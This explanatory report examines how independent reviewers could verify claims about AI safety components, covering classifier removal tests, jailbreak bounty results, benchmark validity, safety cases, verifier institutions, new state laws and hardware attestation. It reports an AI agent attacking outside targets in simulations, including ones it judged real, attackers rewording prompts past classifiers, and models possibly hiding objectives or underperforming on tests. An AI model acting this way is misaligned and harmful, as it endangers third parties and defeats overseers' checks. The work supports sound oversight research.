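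Astra also often noticed signs that its environment was simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as probably real. But the rate in real use could differ from 29%, so that figure is an uncertain estimate even of R₀.

A later AISI test has the same gap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, again with their safeguards disabled. This shows that the models can carry out the attack, but not whether the safeguards would have stopped it.

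### Attackers who adapt

In Sharma and colleagues' two tests without classifiers, 86% of the generated jailbreaks succeeded against a safety-trained Claude model, but only 14% of the prompts from the bounty programme did. The definitions of success differed, but the researchers think the low rate probably comes from participants rewording their questions to get past the classifiers. Some of the rewording presumably made the questions less dangerous. An attacker who faced no classifier could ask directly, so replaying those prompts with the classifiers off probably understates the risk without them, and therefore how much the classifiers matter.

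Testing with a fixed set of prompts can also overstate a classifier's effectiveness. Attackers learn from their failures, so a classifier that stops 95% of last year's jailbreaks may stop far fewer of next year's. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI found a way around every system it tested, although the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme broke one of their intermediate designs, with substantial effort and automated tools.

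Against a determined attacker, a classifier may mainly add delay and effort. That can be valuable, since staff have more time to notice an attack and many people will give up, but the percentage of blocked prompts doesn't measure this benefit. A better test would give equally skilled attackers the same amount of time against the system with and without the classifier, and let them adapt to each version. The reviewer should also date the result, because a new attack technique could make it obsolete within weeks.

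### Layers that interact

A reviewer has to measure how independent two layers are. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less closely with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Real systems probably fall between the two columns of the table above, and layers that work in different ways are likely to be closer to the left-hand column.

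In some designs, turning a component off can mean more than one thing. In Anthropic's newer system, only the traffic that the probe flags, about 5.5%, reaches the larger classifier. If an engineer turned the probe off, nothing would reach the larger classifier and the filter would stop working. But the engineer could instead send all traffic straight to the larger classifier, which might protect users about as well but would use much more compute. Whether the probe looks essential may therefore depend on which of these tests the reviewer chooses.

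If the larger classifier were removed, the company could refuse everything the probe flags. No more harm would get through than before, but the system would refuse 5.5% of traffic instead of 0.05%. A removal test that counted only harm would then rate the larger classifier as unimportant, because its main contribution would be to spare innocent users. But a company would be unlikely to keep a filter that refused so much traffic, so a reviewer has to ask what the company would realistically run in place of the component being tested.

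### Where to draw the line

Even after a perfect removal test, someone has to decide how large the result must be before a component counts as critical. With a cut-off of 5 for risk achievement worth, both classifiers would qualify in the left-hand column of the table and neither would in the right-hand column. With a cut-off of 2, the input classifier would qualify in both columns.

The result also depends heavily on the unit of harm. Sharma and colleagues offer a simplified model in which an attacker needs help with a series of separate steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, even with the classifiers on. If an unguarded model always gives a detailed answer, removing the classifiers multiplies the risk per answer by only about 1.7. But an attacker who needs detailed answers to ten steps in a row would succeed only 0.6% of the time against the guarded model,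 so removing the classifiers multiplies the risk per completed project by about 165. These figures are only illustrative, because the steps in a real weapons project are not independent or equally hard, but they show why a register would have to fix the unit of harm and the cut-off before anyone ran the test. Otherwise the developer could pick whichever gave the more convenient answer.

### Using a safety case to find what depends on the classifier

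A reviewer can use a safety case to set the cut-off less arbitrarily. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives (what counts as "safe enough"), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and scope (the conditions under which all this holds, including assumptions about, for example, how well the safeguards work). The reviewer can mark every claim that relies on the classifier, suppose that those claims are false, and see which conclusions no longer follow.

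Suppose the chatbot maker's objective is that fewer than 5% of harmful requests get a harmful answer, and the classifiers' misses are independent. With both classifiers on, the rate is 0.6%. Removing the output classifier raises it to 3%, which still meets the objective, but removing the input classifier instead raises it to 6%, which doesn't. The safety conclusion therefore depends on the input classifier but not on the output classifier. If the objective were 1%, it would depend on both. The chatbot maker still has to defend its objective, but it has to do so for the whole system and can't choose a separate standard for each component.

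Sometimes the conclusion doesn't depend on a classifier. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case based on the claim that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever its users ask. The system they describe includes an AI assistant that monitors activity and reports suspected misuse to staff, but the main argument would probably hold without it. For more capable models, they suggest that developers could argue instead that effective safeguards are in place. The chatbot maker might have to switch to that argument if a new model did well on its biology tests. The whole argument would then depend on the classifier, which had been an extra precaution, even if nobody had changed the classifier's code.

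This also gives the reviewer a way to catch inconsistent statements. If the company declares its classifier safety-critical but argues in its safety case that the model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, it should explain the inconsistency. Either it is exaggerating the classifier's importance, or it has less confidence in its capability tests than the safety case suggests.

But the developer usually writes the safety case and can choose which components its argument relies on. Buhl and colleagues note that critics say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work. So a safety case can show that its conclusion depends on the classifier, but the reviewer still needs a removal test to find out whether the classifier does what the argument assumes.

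Such tests can't check some of those assumptions. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the inference from what was observed to what is claimed. The paper accepts that behavioural tests are often adequate for limited claims, such as robustness within specified bounds. But they can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that conceals them during the test leaves the same record as one that has none. A removal test could therefore support the claim that a classifier blocks most weapons requests from users. It would give much weaker support to the claim that the classifier will stop an agent like Astra from attacking outsiders, if the agent might behave differently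 once it believes nobody is testing it.

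## How can a reviewer test whether an evaluation suite measures safety?

The chatbot maker's biology suite prevents harm only if its result can change a decision, so a reviewer needs to compare what the company does after seeing the score with what it would have done without it. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from a removal test, because a given model gives customers the same answers whether or not anyone has tested it.

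Nobody can observe what the company would have done, but a reviewer can check three conditions, in this order:

1. The suite measures the hazard that the declaration names.
2. It detects models already known to have that hazard.
3. A written rule ties its result to release or safeguards.

The order saves effort, because even a strict rule is worthless if the score behind it measures something else.

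### Does the suite measure the stated hazard?

A test has construct validity if its scores track what it is supposed to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, distinguishes several kinds of evidence for this. A reviewer of the biology suite would ask whether the questions cover the stages of weapons work where help would matter most, and whether the scores agree with those from other tests of dangerous biology. The scores should also differ from those on tests of unrelated skills, and models that score highly should give people more help in practice.

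A reviewer should start by asking the developer to write down what the hazard is and why the suite's questions represent it. Many developers would struggle to answer. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. About half of the papers behind them discussed validity, and nearly all had at least one weakness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of safety benchmarks explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard.

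### The *Safetywashing* study

A larger model may score better on a "safety" benchmark simply because it is better at answering questions, and its developer can then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often benchmarks allow this. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
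2. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have the same average and spread, so that none counted for more just because its scores varied more.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
4. They scored the models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the rank correlation with the capabilities score.

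A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings have the same order, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means no overall tendency either way. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The differences in rank, d, are 0, 0, 0, −1 and 1, so their squares add up to 2. With n models, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9.

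With only five models, two unrelated rankings would correlate at least this closely about one time in 24, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that the safety benchmark measures capability.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. Some of the results were:

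| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
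| Human jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite known tricks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The first four were poor measures of anything separate from capability, while benchmarks for bias and jailbreak resistance were mostly good ones. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but their correlations with capability were at opposite ends of the range. For this reason, Ren and colleagues want developers to measure the correlation rather than argue about it in the abstract.

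The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject being tested. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20.

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A suite that scored models at random would also have a low correlation.

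### What later studies found

The 26 models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. The closest thing to a replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. The findings held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

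The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure bias. For example, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, although BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new models.

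They also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. This may be because the benchmarks measure their concepts badly, or because a concept such as bias covers several separate things. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) similarly argues that safety benchmarks measure concepts that involve value judgements and depend on context. The scoring method also mattered. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge predicted their similarity better than whether they shared a label. If the company's suite agrees with another safety test, a reviewer should therefore check whether the agreement comes merely from a shared scoring method.

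*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that take actions using software tools. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The success rate on safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16 with MMLU across 20 models, though the correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine tested.

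A company could make its suite look independent of capability by choosing the scoring formula or the set of models, so a register would need to fix both in advance. The check need not take much computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end chips, but they have published their results, so a reviewer could run a new suite on some of the same models and compare the results with theirs.

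### When a high correlation is no objection

A serious objection to using any of this against the biology suite is that a test of dangerous capability should correlate with general capability. A model that knows more about most subjects will usually know more about dangerous microbes too. The correlation for WMDP in the table is −0.88 only because Ren and colleagues reversed the scores so that less weapons knowledge counted as safer. Unreversed, it would be +0.88, about as high as QuALITY's. They still concluded that such tests are generally not prone to safetywashing, since a developer can't improve the reversed score just by building a more capable model.

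A high correlation alone therefore can't refute the chatbot maker's declaration. It is stronger evidence against a suite meant to measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it is honest or refuses harmful requests. A correlation near zero would be more worrying for the biology suite, since it might mean that the scores are mostly noise.

But a very high correlation could still weaken the importance claim. If the company could predict the biology score from a general knowledge test it already runs, the suite might be redundant, like an output classifier that catches nothing new. To check, the reviewer could compare a model with a copy that has had its knowledge of dangerous biology removed. The two should get nearly the same general scores, so only a test that measures the specific hazard would distinguish them.

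With enough models, a reviewer can also adjust statistically for general capability. Wang and colleagues did this for AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how far agents carry out harmful tasks. After adjustment, its safety scores still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. This suggests that AgentHarm measures willingness to comply with harmful requests and not just knowledge, although with 19 models the plausible range for the correlation was 0.17 to 0.97.

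### Questionnaires and agents

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence of what an agent built on the same model will do. An agent runs inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions for planning.

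They describe four differences between questionnaires and real agents. First, the inputs differ. A questionnaire might tell the model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself, while a real agent would have to work out the situation from office messages that include lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email announcing an update. Second, a questionnaire offers a few fixed options, while an agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless. Third, an agent gets feedback over many steps. Fourth, an agent's scaffold changes how the model reasons and what it remembers.

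Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments to support their argument. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carried them out when running as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another experiment, standard safety training made a badly behaved model look well behaved in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Their argument is a problem for MACHIAVELLI, which they class as a questionnaire. It passed the capability test in *Safetywashing* but may be weak evidence of how agents behave.

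The argument concerns tests of behaviour, so it doesn't directly apply to a suite that measures what a model can do, but scaffolds raise capabilities too. In one study, a scaffold raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. If the chatbot maker tests the model alone and then sells an agent with web search and laboratory software, the biology scores could greatly understate what the agent can do.

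### Testing the suite on known cases

Suppose a reviewer runs the biology suite on 20 models that have the hazard and 20 that lack it. The suite flags 12 of the first group and 3 of the second, so it detects 60% of the hazardous models and wrongly flags 15% of the others. With so few models, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%.

The meaning of a pass or a flag also depends on how common the hazard is. If 20 of 200 new models had the hazard, then at the same rates the suite would flag 12 of them and 27 of the harmless ones, so only 31% of the flagged models would be hazardous. Of the 161 models that passed, eight would be hazardous. Passing would therefore halve the chance that a model is hazardous, from 10% to about 5%, which is useful but falls well short of showing that the model is safe.

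The reviewer should also compare the suite with a trivial alternative that requires no testing, such as flagging every model. Benchmark developers often report the F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous models detected with the share of flags that are correct. If p is the share of models that are hazardous, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.667 when half are hazardous. The biology suite's F1 is 0.686, and one fewer detection would have put it below flagging everything. A fairer measure is the average of the suite's accuracy on hazardous models and its accuracy on non-hazardous ones, which is 72.5% for the suite and 50% for flagging everything.

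A useless judge that labels every record "unsafe" would get a respectable score on the R-Judge benchmark. Wang and colleagues calculated that it would earn an F1 of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested, all of which distinguished safe from unsafe records to some degree.

Known cases are hard to find for biological weapons, because nobody has a collection of models that have demonstrably helped to build one. The reviewer would probably have to make substitutes, for example by training some models on hazardous material and removing it from others. Forty large models would be expensive, and small ones might not behave like the product. The hazardous ones would also need secure storage. The company shouldn't see any of the models before the test, since it could adjust the suite to recognise them.

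### Checking the questions one by one

A suite can also miss hazardous models because some of its questions are faulty. The best recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Both measure capability, not safety, so they serve here only as examples of what a reviewer can find by examining individual questions closely.

SWE-bench Verified was already a curated set of 500 problems when OpenAI audited it. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found material flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the automatic checks required particular details and rejected many working solutions. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were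 more likely to be faulty. But even if all the others were perfect, about 16% of the 500 would have flaws.

The replacement for a faulty benchmark can also be faulty. SWE-Bench Pro was meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified, but NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later audit found serious faults in about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks.

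Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. According to a breakdown by systems-analysis.ru, 135 of the 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed.

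Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose after the correction while rankings stayed broadly the same. Stable rankings are reassuring to someone who only wants to know which model is best, but less so to a company that withholds any model scoring above a fixed level. Suppose the limit on the biology suite is 50% and a model can correctly answer 60% of the questions. If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong, the model will lose credit for correct answers and score about 48%, and the company will release it. In a test for dangerous knowledge, errors that understate a model's ability therefore make it look safer than it is.

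A reviewer can check a sample of the questions rather than all of them. If experts examine 50 questions chosen at random and find no faults, the share of faulty questions in the whole suite is probably below 6%. The sample has to be random, and the company should not choose it.

### Does the result change a decision?

The chatbot maker's managers look at the biology scores before a release, but nothing obliges them to act on them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers' safety plans at the time used evaluations. The developer identifies ways a model could cause harm, designs tasks that stand in for those harms and tries to get the model to do the tasks. Success triggers an action, such as withholding the release. The paper also mentions capability thresholds set in advance, called "red lines", where development must stop, and "yellow lines", where it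 may continue only with extreme caution.

A checkable rule for the biology suite might be: "If a model with its tools scores above 50%, we will not release it until the weapons classifier has passed an independent test." This specifies the score, the conditions of the test and the action. The reviewer should confirm that the company wrote the rule before seeing the results, find out who can waive it, and ask what happened when earlier models exceeded the limit. If none did, the limit may be too high to matter. The reviewer also needs evidence that the company ran the full suite on the model it released. Running the tests in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, could help provide that evidence.

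Waivers can remove much of a suite's value. If a suite detects 60% of hazardous models and managers waive the rule for handling flagged models half the time, the suite will stop only 30% of the hazardous models. Even without waivers, a flag adds no protection if the company would put the same classifier on every model anyway. In that case, the developer's claim that the suite is safety-critical is false.

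A binding rule also gives the company a reason to want low scores. The company might test a model without its usual tools, or give up after a few attempts to get a good answer. So the better the suite does on the decision test, the more closely a reviewer has to check how the company ran it.

### Publishing the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would help with that. They want regulation to require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them, with review by outside experts. For a model that already exists, they discuss three:

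- the developer has considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous thing either;
- the testers have brought out everything the model can do.

The chatbot maker would have to explain, for instance, why a model that fails the biology questions couldn't still help someone by translating laboratory manuals or finding suppliers. To justify the third assumption, the maker might give testers a version without safety training and let them train it further. Developers who use today's tests to predict the dangers of future models would have to defend more assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

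Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify such assumptions when the danger is misuse by people. They see no clear way to do so when the danger is an AI system acting on its own, because the system might find methods that no human tester thought of, or deliberately do badly on the test. They still want development to halt if the justifications are inadequate. Taken literally, that could stop much of the work on advanced agents, so the proposal will be hard to adopt in full.

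A register could ask developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations without requiring them to halt development when those assumptions are poorly justified. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations are worth running even when their assumptions are shaky, as long as nobody uses them to argue that a system is safe. The chatbot maker could declare its suite safety-critical because a high score stops a release, and list the suite's assumptions in the same entry. It could leave out details that would help an attacker, which Barnett and Thiergart also accept. An outside biologist who knew of a route to the hazard that the questions didn't cover could then challenge a specific assumption.

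## Who can verify a declaration, and how do they know the declared component is in use?

A removal test is of little use unless the tester knows how to run it, has access to the company's systems and has nothing to gain from the result. The chatbot maker's own engineers have the knowledge and the access, but their employer wants a particular result. Aviation authorities face a similar problem when they let manufacturers certify some of their own work. For an outside tester, the register's operator could use its own staff, a public AI institute, an accredited auditor or an independent verification organisation, which is an expert body with a public licence to assess AI systems.

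### Four possible verifiers

These ratings are judgements rather than findings.

| | Expertise | Access | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register's own staff | Good with documents, probably weak on machine learning | Whatever the company files | High | Could refuse or remove an entry |
| Public AI institute | Strong | Mostly by agreement with the company | No commercial stake, but exposed to politics | Little, unless a law grants it |
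| Accredited auditor | Strong on records and internal controls | Set by contract or law | Depends on who pays | Can withhold a clean report |
| Independent verification organisation | Strong within its speciality | Set by contract or law | Depends on who pays | Little of its own |

Register staff could read the design documents behind a purpose claim, but they would struggle to write the disguised weapons requests that a removal test needs. The UK's AI Security Institute can write them, but Seth and Sankarapu note that such institutes test new models before release because developers voluntarily give them access. Governments can also change an institute's job. In 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States replaced its safety institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

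An auditor would be well suited to finding out whether managers had waived the release rule for the biology tests, since this mostly involves tracing records and interviewing people. The categories of auditor and verification organisation overlap, and California law defines verification organisations as AI auditors with a special designation from the state.

It makes sense to divide the work by claim. Register staff could check the identity claim if the technology made that simple enough, an auditor could check documents and decisions, and an institute or verification organisation could run the removal test. One of them would have to be responsible for the overall result. Otherwise, each might assume that another had checked the part that failed.

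### What a verification organisation would examine

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that an independent verification organisation check a particular AI service against stated requirements and issue a finding, favourable or not. The finding would apply only within an "evaluation boundary", a written description of what the organisation examined. This would cover the system's version and components, its permitted uses, its users, the outside data and tools that affect its output, the safety controls under review, and anything left out.

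Suppose an organisation finds that the chatbot's weapons classifier works well in the March version of the consumer app, on requests in English. That finding would not apply to the June version, to requests in Korean or to the interface for business customers. Kalkar and colleagues want a new review whenever the model or the software around it changes, because a system's risks depend on its settings and on who uses it. They report that leading labs release a new model about every two months, so a finding renewed once a year could be out of date for most of that year.

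A written boundary helps verify the identity claim, because the reviewer has to record exactly which version the finding covers. It helps less with the importance claim, because the finding concerns the whole service even though the record lists its components. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the chatbot was safe enough without ever switching the classifier off. For a register, reviewers would have to answer a narrower question, such as how many more answers about weapons customers would get without this classifier.

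Before testing, the organisation would write a plan specifying the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needs. An oversight body would decide whether its requests were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. If the company still withheld something, the organisation could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the company would not pass by withholding it. Legal authority to demand evidence may not be enough to obtain it. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer to answer data requests about its algorithm. The agency failed to supply the credible and complete records that the state's auditor general requested in time, and the audits suffered.

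EU market surveillance authorities can already demand documents from companies, but Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the bodies in their proposal do not exist yet. Nobody has tried the design. The researchers' affiliations also suggest a professional interest in a large market for outside evaluation, though that doesn't make the design wrong.

### What the new laws require

None of the main laws and codes on AI audits appears to make a verifier judge the importance of a single component.

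California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model, employs qualified people and is not controlled by the company it assesses. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. The main inducement is that if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case.

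The other law, AB 1405, creates a registry of auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the registry must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". SB 813 defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The weapons classifier could be covered if a law required the company to have one. The auditor would then check whether the company had complied, which it can do by running a classifier that makes no difference.

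Illinois goes further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification. The audits start in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

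According to LegiScan's summary of *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including their mitigations, and the law also regulates auditors' access and the publication of results. Suppose the chatbot maker is large enough for the law to apply and promises in its framework to run the weapons classifier on all traffic. An auditor might well check whether the company kept that promise, but could confirm that it did without asking how much risk the classifier removes.

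New York nearly had a similar rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the RAISE Act originally required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but the final version dropped this requirement. The final version, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that large developers must state in their transparency reports how far third-party evaluators were involved, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that none were. A later New York State Senate bill provides for regulation of third-party verifiers, with rules that a state office would update as the verification market changes.

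In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories test such a model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators assess it. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators assess the model's risks and might test its safeguards in doing so, but they need not work out how much each safeguard contributes.

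### Who pays the verifier

SB 813 lets a verification organisation charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable finding, but the organisation may still hope for more work next year. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

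The chatbot maker could shop around in the same way. One reviewer might test the classifier on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, while another hires skilled attackers for a month. The test with old jailbreaks is cheaper and will probably make the classifier look better. Patent pools that pay outside assessors to examine members' patents also have to worry about whom the assessor wants to please.

Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay into a compulsory fund. A separate administrator would choose the verifier and pay it for completed stages of work, with no extra money for a clean result or for finding more faults. The verifier could not sell the company advice on fixing the problems it found. Their main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which US companies fund through compulsory fees. The precedent is only partial, because those fees pay for supervising auditors,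 and listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors. A compulsory fund would need legislation, so a voluntary register might have to assign reviewers by rotation instead.

Pay can compromise evaluators' independence, and so can their ties to lab employees, whom they often know and agree with about which risks matter. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. This could help greatly with removal tests, since it is hard to switch off a component from outside. But an evaluator invited by the company may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings, and Kalkar and colleagues report tensions over publication already.

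### Registering a fingerprint

However good the verifier, the result applies only to the classifier that the verifier tested. The chatbot maker could prove that it is running the same one as follows:

1. The company gathers the classifier's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its threshold, and the routing rules that determine which messages reach it and what happens to those it flags.
2. A program turns each of these into a hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The company puts the hashes on the register.
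3. The reviewer confirms that the files under test have those hashes, runs the removal test and adds the result to the entry.
4. The company runs the classifier in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the owner of the machine should be unable to read or alter.
5. The chip measures the software in the enclave and signs a report of the measurements with a secret key that never leaves the hardware.
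6. An outsider checks the signature and compares the report with the register. The outsider should also send a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that the company can't reuse an old report.

This signed report is the attestation. If the company replaced its March classifier with a smaller one in June, the hashes would no longer match. Separate hashes also show what changed. A company might adjust its threshold every week in response to complaints about wrongful refusals, and repeating the whole removal test each time would be excessive. The register could instead approve a range of thresholds that the reviewer had tested, and require a new test only when the weights or routing rules changed.

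### *Attestable Audits*

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that does this for a whole language model and its test scores. They assume that the developer won't show anyone the model's weights and the auditor won't show the developer the test questions. Each side checks that an enclave is genuine, then encrypts its files and sends them to it. The enclave runs the tests, releases only the overall score, and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. Later, a user can question the model inside an enclave and receive, with each answer, signed evidence that the answer came from the model with that score.

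This would work well for the biology suite. If the release team saved time by running only fifty of the several hundred questions, the hash of the question file would reveal it. But because a model's answers vary from run to run, the team could still run the full suite several times and register only the lowest score. The register would therefore have to require every result.

The researchers tested their design with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors rather than the far faster graphics chips (GPUs) that run most AI. To save memory, they stored each of the model's weights less precisely, except in the GPU run used for comparison.

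| | Ordinary processor with enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, the cost with an enclave is about 48 times that of a GPU. The figure they report, 21.7 times, is the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave.

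Running a suite of 300 questions in the enclave, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost about $17 and take 45 hours, compared with 36 cents and 25 minutes on the GPU. A company could easily afford that once per release, but the prototype is far too slow for live traffic, where a customer would wait nearly two minutes for a 200-token answer. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but the technology they describe could not split one model across several GPUs, which the largest models require. A safety classifier can be much smaller than the model it guards, so it would be easier to fit on one GPU.

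Compression creates another problem, because a compressed model may behave differently from the original. The enclave can certify that a compressed model came from a particular full-sized one, and the design lets a company offer the compressed model's score as an approximation of the original's. The compressed model was 7.5 percentage points less accurate on general knowledge, partly because the two models could take in different amounts of text. On a test for dangerous biology, a drop of that size could bring a model's score below the limit for release. The register should therefore hold the fingerprint of the version that customers use, and the reviewer should test that version.

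Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. That would be a problem if the declaring company also made the chips. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, and a report from a compromised chip would look genuine. Running the test on hardware from several makers would let people choose which report to believe, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then expose the weights and the questions.

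### Zero-knowledge proofs

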